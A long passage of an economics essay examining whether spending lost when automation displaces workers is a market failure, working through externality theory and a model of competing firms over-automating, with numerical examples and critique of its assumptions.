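# Are Demand Losses from Automation an Externality That Justifies Intervention?

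## What counts as an externality, and what does not

Automation uses machines or software to do work that people did before. It raises output per worker, but some workers lose their jobs. When those workers spend less, businesses that had nothing to do with the layoffs lose sales. Economists disagree about whether those lost sales are a market failure, meaning a case where private decisions leave people worse off than they need to be, or only a transfer of money from some people to others.

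In a hypothetical layoff, an insurance company pays a claims clerk $4,000 a month, then replaces her with software that does the same work for $1,000, saving $3,000 a month. She finds part-time work at $1,500 a month, so her income falls by $2,500 and she cuts her monthly spending by $2,000. A café, a garage and a clothes shop near her home lose those sales. Their owners had no say in the layoff, and the insurer had no reason to consider them.

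One of three ways to read the lost sales is as a transfer between people. The insurer's shareholders now have $3,000 of the clerk's old wage (or its policyholders do, if premiums fall), and the software vendor has the rest. If the recipients spend what the clerk has stopped spending, a restaurant across town gains the business that the café lost. Total sales stay the same, though the clerk and the café owner are poorer and others are richer.

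The loss may also be a price effect. The café is short of customers, so it cuts the price of lunch from $12 to $11 and fills its tables again. It serves as many lunches as before, but the owner earns a dollar less on each one and regular customers save a dollar each time.

Or the café keeps its price at $12, sells fewer lunches, and sends a waiter home, while no other business gains the lost sales. The economy then loses output. The café could have made those lunches, the waiter wanted to serve them, and no one else's gain offsets the loss.

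A single layoff can move sales elsewhere, change prices and reduce output, and the case for intervention depends on how much of each occurs, which is the practical dispute. If sales have only moved or prices have only adjusted, a government that blocks the layoff spares one person a loss by denying another a gain, and it has to defend that as fair. A government could in principle make everyone better off if output has been lost.

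The question reached a wide audience in late February 2026, when Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, and its co-author Alap Shah published an imaginary memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI agents replace office workers, spending collapses and unemployment reaches 10.2% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Share prices dipped that week, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) raised the possibility that the memo was partly to blame. Economists were mostly unimpressed. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Albrecht, 2026) replied that in markets "one person's lost revenue becomes someone else's cost savings". But a few days later *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) used a formal model to conclude that competing firms automate too much, causing a deadweight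 loss, a loss to some people that is no one else's gain.

### Smoke and bread

An externality is a cost or benefit that a decision imposes on others and that the decision-maker does not take into account. The standard example is factory smoke. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010) lists its harms to people who neither make nor buy the factory's goods: a worse life for nearby homeowners, higher medical bills and lost tourist trade. The factory's private cost covers its wages, fuel and materials, while the social cost also includes the harm to neighbours. Because the owner pays only the private cost, the factory produces more than it would if the owner had to pay the full social cost. Externalities can also be benefits. A company's research adds to knowledge that other companies use without paying, so companies left to themselves do too little of it.

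The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, named after the British economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed the idea in 1920. The tax equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. If the smoke from one more tonne of steel costs the neighbours $40, the tax is $40 a tonne. The mill still makes every tonne that is worth more than its full cost, including the harm to neighbours, so some smoke remains.

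Suppose a new bakery opens and the price of bread falls. The old baker loses income and perhaps the business. The new baker took no account of this, so on the bare definition the old baker's loss is an externality as well. Yet taxing the new bakery would be an odd policy, because customers save what the old baker loses on each loaf.

The distinction between technological and pecuniary externalities comes from Jacob Viner. *On the definition of externality as a missing market* (Berta, 2017) says that Viner drew it in 1931 to clear up a long-standing confusion about why an industry's costs can fall as it grows. A technological externality changes what other people can produce or enjoy in a way that no price accounts for. For example, soot dirties a laundry's sheets whatever the price of clean sheets. A pecuniary externality, or price effect, works only through market prices, so in well-functioning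 markets one side's loss is the other side's gain.

One rough test is whether the injured party can still produce as much as before. *Which is a sign of the market working*, an explainer on the advocacy site Libertarianism.org, applies this test to automation. Self-checkout machines lower the demand for cashiers and so their wages, but cashiers can still do the same work as before. The explainer treats such effects as evidence that the market is working. The example does not cover the shops where cashiers used to spend those wages, and whether the shops' losses are also a pure price effect needs a separate argument.

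The argument depends on two more ideas. The first is Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. If two people are caught in the rain, one with two umbrellas and the other with two coats, the outcome is not Pareto efficient, because trading an umbrella for a coat would help both. The standard is low in one respect, because an economy in which one person owns everything can meet it.

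The other idea is the difference between partial and general equilibrium. An equilibrium is a state in which buyers' and sellers' plans fit together at current prices. Partial equilibrium analysis studies one market and assumes the rest of the economy stays the same. For the new bakery, it covers the price of bread and the incomes of bakers. General equilibrium analysis covers all markets at once, including what households buy with the money they save on bread and where the old baker's assistant goes to work. The layoff looks much worse in partial equilibrium, because a study of the café's street alone includes the loss there but doesn't trace where the $4,000 that the clerk no longer receives goes in the wider economy.

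Scitovsky (1954), in *Two Concepts of External Economies*, tied Viner's distinction to this wider view. He wrote, "In general equilibrium, direct interdependence is the villain of the piece". He used "direct interdependence" to mean one party's effect on another that bypasses prices, as smoke does. Effects that pass through prices do not stop an ideal competitive economy from being Pareto efficient.

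The second concept in Scitovsky's title is looser. Economists who studied how poor countries industrialise counted price effects as external economies too. They worried that a factory's expected profit can be a bad guide to whether it is worth building. A single factory may fail for lack of customers where ten built together would prosper, because each factory's workers would buy from the others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas class their mechanism with these effects and call it the mirror image, because automation is profitable for each firm alone but hurts all firms together.

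The café's lost lunch sales reach it through an ordinary market, as with the bread, but they may still make the economy less efficient, because the definition of a price effect assumes "well-functioning markets". Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, describe the fall in wages from worker-replacing technology as a pecuniary externality, and add that such externalities cause inefficiency when people cannot insure against them. They also name rigid wages and prices as imperfections that can leave an economy short of spending. Whether a pecuniary externality causes a loss to the economy as a whole therefore depends on how well the markets that transmit it work.

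Berta points out that it is risky to settle the matter by choosing a broad or narrow definition. Externalities call for correction, so whoever defines the concept also implicitly decides which policies are legitimate.

### Words for total spending

If output disappears, it is because aggregate demand has fallen. Aggregate demand is total spending on an economy's output by households, firms, government and foreigners. It includes the clerk's lunch, the insurer's new office, a city's road repairs and a foreign airline's order for aircraft.

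A household's marginal propensity to consume is the share of each extra dollar of income that it spends, or of each lost dollar that it cuts from its spending. The clerk's is 0.8, because she lost $2,500 and cut her spending by $2,000. Suppose the insurer's shareholders, who were already better off than she was, have a marginal propensity to consume of 0.3. They spend $900 of their extra $3,000, so household consumption falls by $1,100, before counting whatever the software vendor's staff and owners do with their $1,000.

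The layoff has also moved income from wages to profits. Economists track this shift with the labour share, the percentage of national income that workers receive.

A lower labour share can reduce consumption without reducing aggregate demand. If the shareholders in the example spend their remaining $2,100 on a new warehouse, the builders spend some of their wages on lunches. If no extra investment, public spending or exports fill the gap, total spending falls, and people and equipment can stand idle if wages and prices adjust slowly. The lost output is called an aggregate demand externality. It arises because private decisions ignore their effect on total spending when the economy is below full employment.

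### Harm, and too much of the thing that harms

Even if automation harms some people, it does not follow that the market produces too much of it. This debate often conflates the two issues.

Korinek and Stiglitz point out that if redistribution costs nothing and markets otherwise work, a technology that enlarges what an economy can produce *could* make everyone better off, but that does not mean it will. They describe the Luddites, the English textile workers who opposed machinery in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, as responding rationally to losses for which nobody adequately compensated them.

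The clerk is in the same position. The insurer's shareholders gain $3,000 a month and she loses $2,500. They could compensate her fully and still be $500 a month ahead, but they are not obliged to. The decision does her real harm, even though it produces a net gain for her and the shareholders combined.

If the spending the shops lost has moved elsewhere, the earlier total doesn't change. If it has disappeared, and the shop owners and their staff are together worse off by more than $500, the layoff cost the town more than it saved. Their loss is smaller than the $2,000 in missing sales because a café that sells fewer lunches also buys less food. The insurer profits from the layoff in both cases, so we can't use its profit to tell them apart.

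These two situations support different arguments for government action. The distributive argument is that people who lose from automation should get help. It rests on a judgement about fairness and can succeed even if firms automate exactly the right amount, just as a town may decide to support the ruined baker without believing that it has too many bakeries. The efficiency argument has to show that a different level of automation could leave some people better off and nobody worse off, once the gainers have compensated the losers. This argument doesn't depend on sympathy for anyone in particular, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas deliberately count only firms' profits in their main version of it, giving no weight to workers' welfare.

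In 1962, James Buchanan and William Craig Stubblebine proposed a way to tell the cases apart. The economics blog Knowledge Problem explains it using neighbours who plant flowers. If paying the neighbours would lead them to plant more, there was an unrealised gain, but if they would plant the same number regardless, the payment only transfers money.

For the layoff, the test is whether everyone who loses could together offer the insurer enough to keep the clerk. She would accept a wage cut of at most $2,500 a month to stay, and the insurer would want at least $3,000. The shops would have to provide the other $500 and also outbid any restaurant across town that gains from her dismissal. In practice, hundreds of strangers will never negotiate such a deal, but an efficiency case has to prove that their combined offer would be large enough.

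In one case, the distinction between fairness and efficiency is less clear. Korinek and Stiglitz ask what people would have agreed to before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators. If perfect insurance had been available then, people would have bought cover against their skills losing value, and the winners from a new technology would owe the losers money under contract. No such insurance exists, partly because nobody can write a policy against an invention that nobody has yet described. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that a programme to compensate displaced workers does what the missing insurance would have done, and so improves efficiency even though it looks like redistribution after the event. This is a strong argument for compensating displaced workers, but taken alone it doesn't settle whether their employers should have kept them on.

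## The model in which firms automate too much because rivals lose the sales

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built their model to find out whether employers like the insurer replace too many workers. They conclude that competing firms do, because when a replaced worker loses a wage and spends less, the employer's rivals lose most of those sales. They have revised the paper three times since March 2026, most recently on 20 November (version 4). The equations, the numerical example and the extensions come from the March version, and later versions narrow some of its claims.

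### Workers who are also customers

The model has a single sector with N identical firms. Each firm has the same number of tasks, and a worker or an AI system can do any of them equally well. A worker costs the wage w and the AI costs a smaller amount c, so automating a task saves s = w − c.

Fitting AI into a business costs money too. A firm that automates a share α of its tasks pays an integration cost of (k/2)α² for every task it has, including those people still do. The number k measures how hard integration is. Because α is squared, each additional task costs more to automate than the one before. A firm that has automated a share α pays kα to integrate the next task.

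Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's output. A worker who loses a job to AI recovers a share η of the old wage from a new job, transfers or other income, and η is the income replacement rate. Each automated task therefore takes (1 − η)w out of workers' incomes, and the sector loses the part of this that they would have spent there:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The sector also has outside customers, who spend a fixed amount regardless of what the firms do. In the basic model, the firms' owners spend none of their profits in the sector, and the AI's sellers spend nothing there either.

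Since the firms are identical, they share total sales equally. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving s but loses only ℓ/N in sales, while its rivals lose the rest. The insurer in the clerk's town was an extreme case because it sold no lunches and so lost no lunch sales. A firm in the model loses some sales because its former workers are among its customers.

### What suits one firm and what suits them all

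A firm keeps automating as long as the next task saves more than it costs. That task saves s, costs kα to integrate and loses the firm ℓ/N in sales. The firm stops when the saving equals the two costs, which gives

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

Now suppose that one manager ran all N firms and wanted their total profit to be as large as possible. Every lost sale would then hurt a firm that this manager runs, so the full ℓ would count:

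α = (s − ℓ)/k

The difference between these two shares is the over-automation gap:

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

The gap between the two shares is larger when there are more firms and when each automated task destroys more spending, and smaller when integration is hard. It does not depend on the saving s, because cheaper AI raises both shares by the same amount, at least until one of them reaches 100%.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with seven firms, a wage of 1, and an AI cost of 0.3. Workers spend half their income in the sector (λ = 0.5), displaced workers recover 30% of their wages (η = 0.3), and k is 1. Automating a task therefore saves 0.70 but reduces the sector's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35, and the firm that automates it loses a seventh of those sales, or 0.05. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although their joint profit would be highest at 35%.

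When all seven firms have automated 35% of their tasks, automating the next one saves a firm 0.70, costs 0.35 to integrate and loses it 0.05 in sales, so the firm gains 0.30. Its six rivals lose 0.05 each, or 0.30 in total, so the group gains nothing. Every task after that loses the group money but still profits the firm that automates it, until the firm reaches 65%. This accounts for the extra 30 points.

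In this example, firms earn 0.061 more per task-position at 35% automation, the joint optimum, than they would with no automation. Competition pushes automation to 65%, where they earn only 0.016 more, which eliminates 0.045, or almost three quarters, of the possible gain. Workers lose far more, as their income per task-position falls from 0.755 to 0.545.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the loss a deadweight loss because both groups would be better off at 35%. But the model leaves out anyone outside the sector who might gain the missing sales.

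The 35% is the benchmark for owners alone. A planner who also gave weight to workers' incomes would want less automation. On these numbers, a planner who put a weight of 0.3 on workers' income and 0.7 on profits would choose 5%, and one who put a weight of one third or more on workers' income would allow none. The gap between what firms choose and what such a planner would choose has two parts, which correspond to the two arguments for intervention. One part, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, comes from sales lost to rivals and is the basis of the efficiency argument. The other depends on how much the planner cares about workers relative to owners, and would exist even with a single firm.

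### Why foresight does not help

Every firm in the model knows all of this. The table shows one firm's profit per task-position, relative to a sector in which nobody automates. The firm chooses between 35% and 65% automation, and so do its six rivals as a group.

| | Six rivals automate 35% | Six rivals automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +0.061 | −0.029 |
| This firm automates 65% | +0.106 | +0.016 |

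The firm earns 0.045 more by choosing 65%, whatever its rivals do. That choice costs each of its six rivals 0.015, or 0.09 in total. When all seven firms choose 65%, each gains 0.045 from its own decision and loses 0.09 from the other six firms' decisions, a net loss of 0.045.

Automating to 65% is what game theorists call a dominant strategy, a choice that is best regardless of what others do. Rivals' automation lowers the firm's profit but does not change how much it gains from automating the next task, so a better forecast of what rivals will do would not change its decision. Trust would have been enough for the factories that could prosper only if ten opened together, because each owner would have built if confident that the others would. Here, a firm certain that its rivals would stop at 35% would still go to 65%, so a promise to hold back would fail unless somebody could enforce it.

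The model has only one period, so firms can't punish a rival that automates when the others hold back. Real firms compete repeatedly, which sometimes sustains such restraint. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that it would here, because outsiders can't easily observe how much of its work a firm has automated. Automation is also expensive to reverse, so retaliation comes too late.

Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, recognised in the model Marx's idea of coercive competition, in which competition forces each firm to do what is rational for its own survival and so undermines the conditions that all firms need. The mechanisms are similar, but Marx expected crises, whereas the firms in the numerical example lose most of an extra profit and still finish slightly ahead of where they began.

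### Why a monopolist would not over-automate

If there is only one firm, ℓ/N equals ℓ and the gap is zero. The firm that saves the wage also bears the entire loss of sales, so it stops automating at 35% on its own. With two firms the gap is 17.5 percentage points, which is half the largest possible distortion. With seven it is 30, and it never exceeds 35 however many more join.

An agreement among only some of the firms would remove part of the excess automation. If four of the seven merged or made a binding pact, they would take account of four sevenths of the lost sales and automate 50% of their tasks, while the other three would still automate 65%.

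Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude, counterintuitively, that over-automation should be worst in fragmented industries and mildest at dominant technology companies. They suggest looking for it in customer support, where thousands of firms are replacing human agents at once, in software services, and in the back offices of competing banks.

That conclusion depends heavily on the model having only one sector. A company with a monopoly on lunches bears the whole fall in lunch sales, but it loses nothing when its former workers also buy fewer haircuts and car repairs. In an economy with many sectors, even a monopolist would ignore most of the spending that its layoffs remove. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs in one sector reduce spending in others, and say that their single-sector model therefore understates the problem. The model also overstates how much market power limits excess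 automation. Because it fixes output, it leaves out well-known faults of monopoly, such as producing too little in order to charge more.

### When it becomes a prisoner's dilemma

Without integration costs (k = 0), automating any task adds s − ℓ/N to a firm's profit, so the firm automates every task if that amount is positive and none if it is negative. Automating a task adds s − ℓ to the firms' combined profit. When the saving s lies between ℓ/N and ℓ, every firm automates completely, although all of them would earn more if none automated.

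This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose a task costs 1.0 in wages or 0.6 with AI, displaced workers recover none of their lost income, and workers spend all their income in the sector. Automating a task then saves 0.4 and destroys 1.0 of sales. If one of seven firms automates alone, it gains 0.26 per task after bearing its seventh of the lost sales. If all seven automate, each is 0.60 worse off than at the start. A firm that refuses while the other six automate is 0.86 worse off.

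The earlier numbers don't produce this result, because automating a task saves 0.70 and destroys only 0.35 of sales. Without integration costs, full automation would therefore maximise the firms' joint profit too. A dilemma arises only if s is smaller than ℓ, so it depends on both the cost of AI and how much spending the sector loses. If the sector loses the worker's entire wage in sales, as in the dilemma above, even very cheap AI meets that condition, because the saving is always less than the wage. If displaced workers recover 30% of their wages and workers spend half their income in the sector, AI has to cost more than 65% of the wage for the dilemma to arise. Whenever the sector loses less than the full wage, the dilemma ends once AI becomes cheap enough.

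This does not fit well with the March version's description of an arms race "that only intensifies as AI improves". If improvement means easier integration, the gap between competing firms' automation and the joint optimum in the numerical example does widen at first. When k has fallen to 0.65, competing firms automate 100% of tasks, while the joint optimum is about 54%. As k falls further, only the joint optimum can rise, so the gap narrows and closes when the joint optimum also reaches 100%, at a k of 0.35. Workers are then at their poorest, but owners would gain nothing by agreeing to automate less, so the remaining argument is about distribution.

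The same arithmetic weakens a test that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose. They write that in standard competitive models cost-cutting technology raises profits, so falling profits during mass layoffs would be hard to explain without their mechanism. Profits do fall below their starting level in the prisoner's dilemma. But in the numerical example profits rise however many firms compete, so the test would not detect that firms automate nearly twice as much as they should.

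### Changing the assumptions

The March version tests whether the gap closes when several assumptions are relaxed. The table shows how four of these changes affect the seven-firm example, calculated with the March formulas.

| Change to the model | Firms automate | Joint optimum | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| AI produces 10% more per task than a worker | 78% | 35% | 43 |
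| Wages fall as automation spreads | 44% | 26% | 18 |
| Owners spend half their profits in the sector | 61% | 35% | 26 |
| Displaced workers end up earning 20% more | 71% | 80% | −9 |

A firm whose AI produces more than its workers did can take some of its rivals' customers, which gives it another reason to automate. But all the firms do the same, so none of them gains market share. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. The 78% figure assumes that outside customers spend about 1.43 per task-position, close to the level in the March version's own illustration.

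The joint optimum stays at 35% because additional output doesn't raise revenue in the model. Customers' total spending depends on their incomes, so when firms produce more, the price falls in proportion. Customers get more goods for the same money, but the benchmark doesn't count this gain because it includes only profits and wages in money terms. The March version acknowledges this and says it isn't suggesting that better AI makes people worse off overall. "Better AI widens the gap" therefore describes rivalry between firms and is a poor guide to whether society should want less of the technology.

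**Free entry.** Firms' freedom to enter and leave the market doesn't usually prevent over-automation. Lower profits may drive some firms out, but each of the N firms that remain still bears only 1/N of the sales it destroys. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tried a range of parameter values that met their conditions, and in over 94% of cases enough firms entered for over-automation to occur.

Without integration costs, the threat of automation can also keep competitors out. Suppose each firm in the prisoner's dilemma example has a single task, and outside customers spend 10 in total. With two firms, a firm that automates bears half of the lost sales, or 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 it saves. Neither automates, and each earns 5. If entry costs 3, a third firm would enter if it expected nobody to automate, because it would earn 3.33. But with three firms, each bears only a third of the loss,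 so all of them automate and each earns 2.73, which is less than the cost of entry. The third firm therefore stays out, and the first two keep earning 5 each without automating.

**Falling wages.** As displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, wages drop and firms save less by using AI. Economists often expect this to slow automation by itself. In the March version's illustration, the wage drops by half a percent of its original level for each percentage point of tasks that firms automate, and the gap narrows to 18 points. It doesn't close, because a lower wage changes the size of the lost sales but not the fraction that each firm bears. Automation would stop if wages fell almost to the cost of AI, because firms would then save almost nothing by replacing workers.

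However, the 26% joint optimum in this illustration is questionable because it takes the wage as given. Firms acting together would take into account that automation lowers the pay of everyone they still employ. If they also count the sales they lose when those employees have less to spend, their joint profit peaks at about 36%. Competing firms' choice of 44% then costs them 0.005 per task-position, about a ninth of the loss with a fixed wage, and they would earn less at 26% than at 44%. Workers would still prefer 26%. Allowing wages to fall therefore removes most of the harm to owners in this example and leaves little support for the claim that both sides lose.

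If owners spend part of their profits in the sector, it recovers some of the lost sales. When they spend half, the seven firms behave as if there were only four, which reduces the gap by less than 4 points.

That is surprisingly little, because of the integration cost. At the joint optimum, the next task saves 0.70 but costs 0.35 to integrate. This leaves the owners at most 0.35 more to spend, and if they spend half of it, they replace only half of the spending that workers cut. Without integration costs, they would have the whole 0.70, and spending half of it would fully replace the lost sales. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of spending by owners is enough, because each task eliminates more in sales than it saves in costs. The result also depends on what happens to the 0.35. In the model it is simply a cost, but in practice a firm pays it to consultants and engineers, who also spend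 money.

If displaced workers recover their old wage (η = 1), no sales disappear and the gap is zero. If they move to better-paid work, η is greater than 1 and ℓ becomes negative. Automation then adds to the sector's sales, but the firm that pays for it gets only a seventh of the increase, so firms automate too little. If displaced workers earn 20% more than before, for example, firms stop at 71% automation, although 80% would be best for them jointly. The remedy in this case would be a subsidy.

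Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this case possible, since people are finding skilled work in building data centres and energy infrastructure. But they doubt it is typical, because workers who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. The direction of the distortion, and so the choice between a tax and a subsidy, depends on η, which the model takes as given and can't predict.

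The March version also discusses firms that compete on price or quantity, and tasks that are imperfect substitutes. Its informal arguments suggest that the gap would change in size but persist in these cases.

### From March to November

The March abstract went through the alternatives, including basic income, retraining and taxes on profits, and concluded, "Only a Pigouvian automation tax can." By August the abstract, as Ganz quoted it, had dropped the word "Only", and it described the model as one of a "transitioning economy".

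Dropping "only" corrected the claim as well as softening it. Under the March version's own formula, the gap also closes if displaced workers recover their full wage or if all the firms join an enforceable pact. Either may be hard to achieve in practice, but the formula doesn't rule them out.

The mention of a transition matters more, because it implies that the distortion may be temporary. In March, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas called their assumptions of a single period, a single sector and identical firms conservative, meaning that they understated the problem. Not all of the extensions support that. Letting wages fall or owners spend narrows the gap, and as displaced workers find new jobs, η rises and the gap narrows further. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also acknowledged in March that the effect might be too small to detect if workers found new jobs as fast as firms automated, and that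 layoffs had not yet reached the scale at which it would show.

Version 4 goes further, stating that the mechanism "can survive in general equilibrium under adjustment frictions". Adjustment frictions are whatever slows the movement of workers, wages, prices or capital after a shock. This claims only that survival is possible, which is more modest than the March version's assertion that no market force could break the trap. The March model was not a general equilibrium model. It assumed that outside spending was fixed, and it represented falling wages with a simple rule tying pay to automation, without modelling a labour market. A general equilibrium model also has to track who receives the money firms save on wages.

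## Why lost sales are usually a price effect

When the café cut the price of lunch from $12 to $11, the owner lost a dollar on each lunch and a regular customer saved that dollar. The March version of the layoff model subtracts the owner's loss but leaves out the customer's saving. When both are counted, the lost sales revenue cancels out. The seven-firm example still shows a loss, but it has a different cause.

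### Why the dollars cancel

Suppose a town's cafés together sell 1,000 lunches a day at $12, and none is big enough to influence the price. Layoffs reduce demand for lunch, and the price falls by ten cents. On the same 1,000 lunches, the cafés take in $100 a day less and their customers keep $100 more. In general, if the price falls by a small amount dp on a quantity q, sellers lose q × dp and buyers gain q × dp, so the sum is zero.

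The cafés may also serve fewer lunches, say ten a day. A café that takes the price as given keeps serving until the next lunch would cost as much to make as it sells for, so those ten lunches had cost between $11.90 and $12 each to make. By dropping them, the cafés lose less than a dollar a day and free almost $120 worth of food and cooks' time for other uses. If the price fell by only five cents, the cafés would drop about five lunches, so the transfer would be half as large but this loss would be only a quarter as large. Economists therefore say that the gains and losses cancel "to first order", meaning that what remains is negligible when the price change is small.

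The clerks who stop eating out are also worse off. Their loss should be counted once, as the wages they no longer earn.

The lunch example is a simple case of the first welfare theorem: a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if markets are complete. Markets are complete when people can trade everything they care about, including insurance against future misfortunes, at prices everyone faces.

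To prove this, suppose a different arrangement would make one woman better off and nobody worse off. She must be getting goods she can't afford at current prices, or she would already have bought them. Everyone else must be getting goods worth at least as much as what they buy now. So at current prices, the goods in the new arrangement are worth more in total than everything the economy now produces. But firms that maximise profit at those prices already produce the most valuable output they can, so the arrangement is impossible.

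The layoff changes prices, which makes some people richer and others poorer. But if markets are competitive and complete, the theorem applies both before and after the layoff, so there is no waste for a government to remove in either case. Albrecht relies on the same price adjustment in replying to the Citrini memo, arguing that falling prices naturally slow a spiral of layoffs and lost demand because the remaining spending buys more.

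### Adding the buyers to the layoff model

The March model is an unusually pure case of a price effect, because its output never changes. A task yields one unit of output whether a worker or an AI does it. N firms with L tasks each therefore always produce NL units, and they always sell all of them. If customers spend D in total, the price is

p = D/(NL)

In the model, lower spending only reduces the price. Firms lay people off because AI is cheaper, never because they lack customers.

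Suppose again that outside customers spend about 1.43 per task-position. In the seven-firm example, the price is then 1.81 when firms automate 35% of their tasks and 1.70 when they automate 65%. The sector makes the same number of lunches in both cases. Workers, including those who have lost their jobs, buy 21% of the lunches at the higher price and 16% at the lower one, and outside customers buy the rest.

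Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare, built on "nominal flows", leaves out what customers gain from more productive AI. Their basic model has the same omission, since a lower price reduces profits but doesn't count as a gain for anyone.

The March version leaves buyers out of its totals, but its formulas are enough to include them. The table shows the change, per task-position, when automation rises from 35%, where the firms' joint profit is highest, to the 65% that competing firms choose. The right-hand column is for the case where every displaced worker finds a new job at the old wage.

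| Change from 35% to 65% automation | Displaced workers recover 30% of their wages | Displaced workers recover 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' profits | −0.045 | +0.06 |
| Buyers' savings | +0.105 | 0 |
| Workers' pay | −0.21 | 0 |
| Total | −0.15 | +0.06 |

In the middle column, owners save 0.06 in costs after paying for integration, but the price falls by 0.105, so they end up 0.045 worse off. Buyers gain that 0.105, and about four fifths of it goes to the outside customers. The lost sales therefore cancel out of the total, leaving the owners' cost saving of 0.06 and the workers' loss of 0.21.

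Counting goods and labour instead of money gives the same answer. The sector's output doesn't change. The step frees 0.30 of a worker per task-position, and that labour produces 0.09 in new jobs. Running the AI that takes over uses up 0.09 and integrating it uses up 0.15, so the economy has a net loss of 0.15. If the displaced workers had all found equally productive jobs, they would have produced 0.30, and the economy would have had a net gain of 0.06. The difference of 0.21 is labour that nobody uses.

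These totals depend on several assumptions:

- The income that displaced workers recover comes from new jobs, and their pay matches what they produce. If it comes from unemployment benefit instead, taxpayers bear the cost, nobody produces anything in return, and the step loses 0.24.
- Idle time is worth nothing to the people who have it.
- The price of AI equals the cost of the chips, electricity and engineering behind it. If part of the price is profit for the seller, automation costs society less than it costs the firm.
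- A dollar counts equally for everyone. If displaced workers are poorer than the sector's other customers, many people would consider the loss worse than 0.15.

### What remains is idle labour

With everyone counted equally, each automated task frees a worker who produces ηw somewhere else and uses AI that costs c. The economy should therefore automate until the gain from the next task, ηw − c, no longer covers the cost of integrating it, kα. The best rate is

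α = (ηw − c)/k

or zero if that is negative. In the example ηw and c are both 0.3, so the best rate is zero. Society pays 0.3 for a machine to do a job and gets 0.3 back from what the worker does next, which leaves nothing to cover the cost of integration.

This is a stronger case for restraint than Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas make with their profits-only benchmark, which they describe as the most conservative case for intervention. Their benchmark allows 35% automation, but if buyers and workers count equally with owners, none is allowed. Even the monopolist, which stops at 35% because it bears all the lost sales, automates too much by this standard.

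But the reason for restraint is now the gap between the wage, w, and the opportunity cost of labour, meaning what a worker's time would be worth in its next best use. An employer compares the cost of AI with the wage, but the economy as a whole benefits only if AI costs less than the opportunity cost. If a worker on $4,000 a month could produce only $1,200 a month elsewhere, software that costs $2,000 a month saves the employer money and costs the economy $800. The economy would lose this amount even if the worker had never bought anything from the employer or its rivals. The formula for the best rate includes neither the share of income that workers spend in the sector (λ) nor the number of firms (N).

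Two variations on the example separate lost sales from idle labour. Suppose first that the seven firms export everything they make, so their workers buy none of it. Layoffs then don't reduce the sector's sales, so the over-automation gap is zero, and the firms' chosen automation rate and their joint optimum are both 70%. But displaced workers still recover only 30% of their wages, so the best automation rate is still zero. Researchers who looked only at lost sales would miss that firms automate far too much.

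Suppose that the workers do buy from the sector, but those who don't find new jobs are close to retirement and value their free time as highly as the pay they lost. They spend less, the price falls, and owners lose 0.045 by going from 35% to 65%, as before. But the workers' time isn't wasted, so society gains 0.06 from the step. A tax that held firms to 35% would raise their profits but make the economy as a whole poorer.

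Most people who lose their jobs are somewhere in between. If idle time is worth half the wage, the best rate is 35%, the same as the firms' joint optimum. The rates match by coincidence, because workers in the example spend half their income in the sector, so the sales rival firms lose equal the value of the wasted time. There is no reason to expect the two shares to match in a real industry.

The rate of re-employment matters far more. If displaced workers move straight into jobs that pay and produce as much as their old ones, the best automation rate is 70%, which is also what competing firms choose. If idle time has no value, raising automation from 35% to 65% makes the economy richer when displaced workers recover more than 80% of their wages and poorer when they recover less.

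Counting buyers also changes the result on better AI. In the March version, AI that produces 10% more per task than a worker widens the gap by 13 points, because firms automate 78% of their tasks instead of 65% and their joint optimum doesn't move. But the extra output is also worth something to buyers. At market prices, it adds about 0.18 to the value of each automated task, which raises the best automation rate for everyone from zero to about 18%. The gap between that rate and the rate firms choose narrows slightly, from 65 points to 60. The Red Queen race for market share wastes effort from the firms' point of view, but it also gives customers more goods at lower prices.

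### When a lost sale costs society something

The cancellation is least reliable where businesses have market power, meaning that they can charge more than it costs to make one more unit (the marginal cost). Most cafés have some market power. A café might charge $12 for a lunch that takes $7 worth of food and staff time, leaving $5 for rent and profit. If it sells 100 fewer lunches a month, its sales fall by $1,200. Of that, $700 had paid for food and labour that are now available for other uses. The remaining $500 is a real loss, because the café could have made those lunches for less than they were worth to customers.

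Even the $500 may be offset by a gain elsewhere. If a restaurant across town has the same margin and gains the $1,200 in sales, it also gains $500. The town loses the whole $500 only if the money goes to a business that sells at cost or if nobody spends it. The net loss therefore depends on the difference in margins between the businesses that lose customers and those that gain them. After a layoff, it isn't obvious which businesses have the wider margins, because shareholders may well spend their gains on higher-margin goods than a clerk's lunch.

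The lost profit is also much smaller than the lost sales. In the seven-firm example, going from 35% to 65% automation reduces sales by 0.105. If prices didn't fall, firms had a 20% margin, and nobody else gained the sales, the lost profit would be 0.021, a tenth of what workers lose in pay.

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, derived the rule for valuing lost sales in a related problem. They asked how many firms will enter a market if anyone can do so by paying a set-up cost. A new firm takes some sales from existing ones, which they call business stealing. One more firm changes the total surplus of buyers and sellers by

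entrant's profit − (price − marginal cost) × output that existing firms give up

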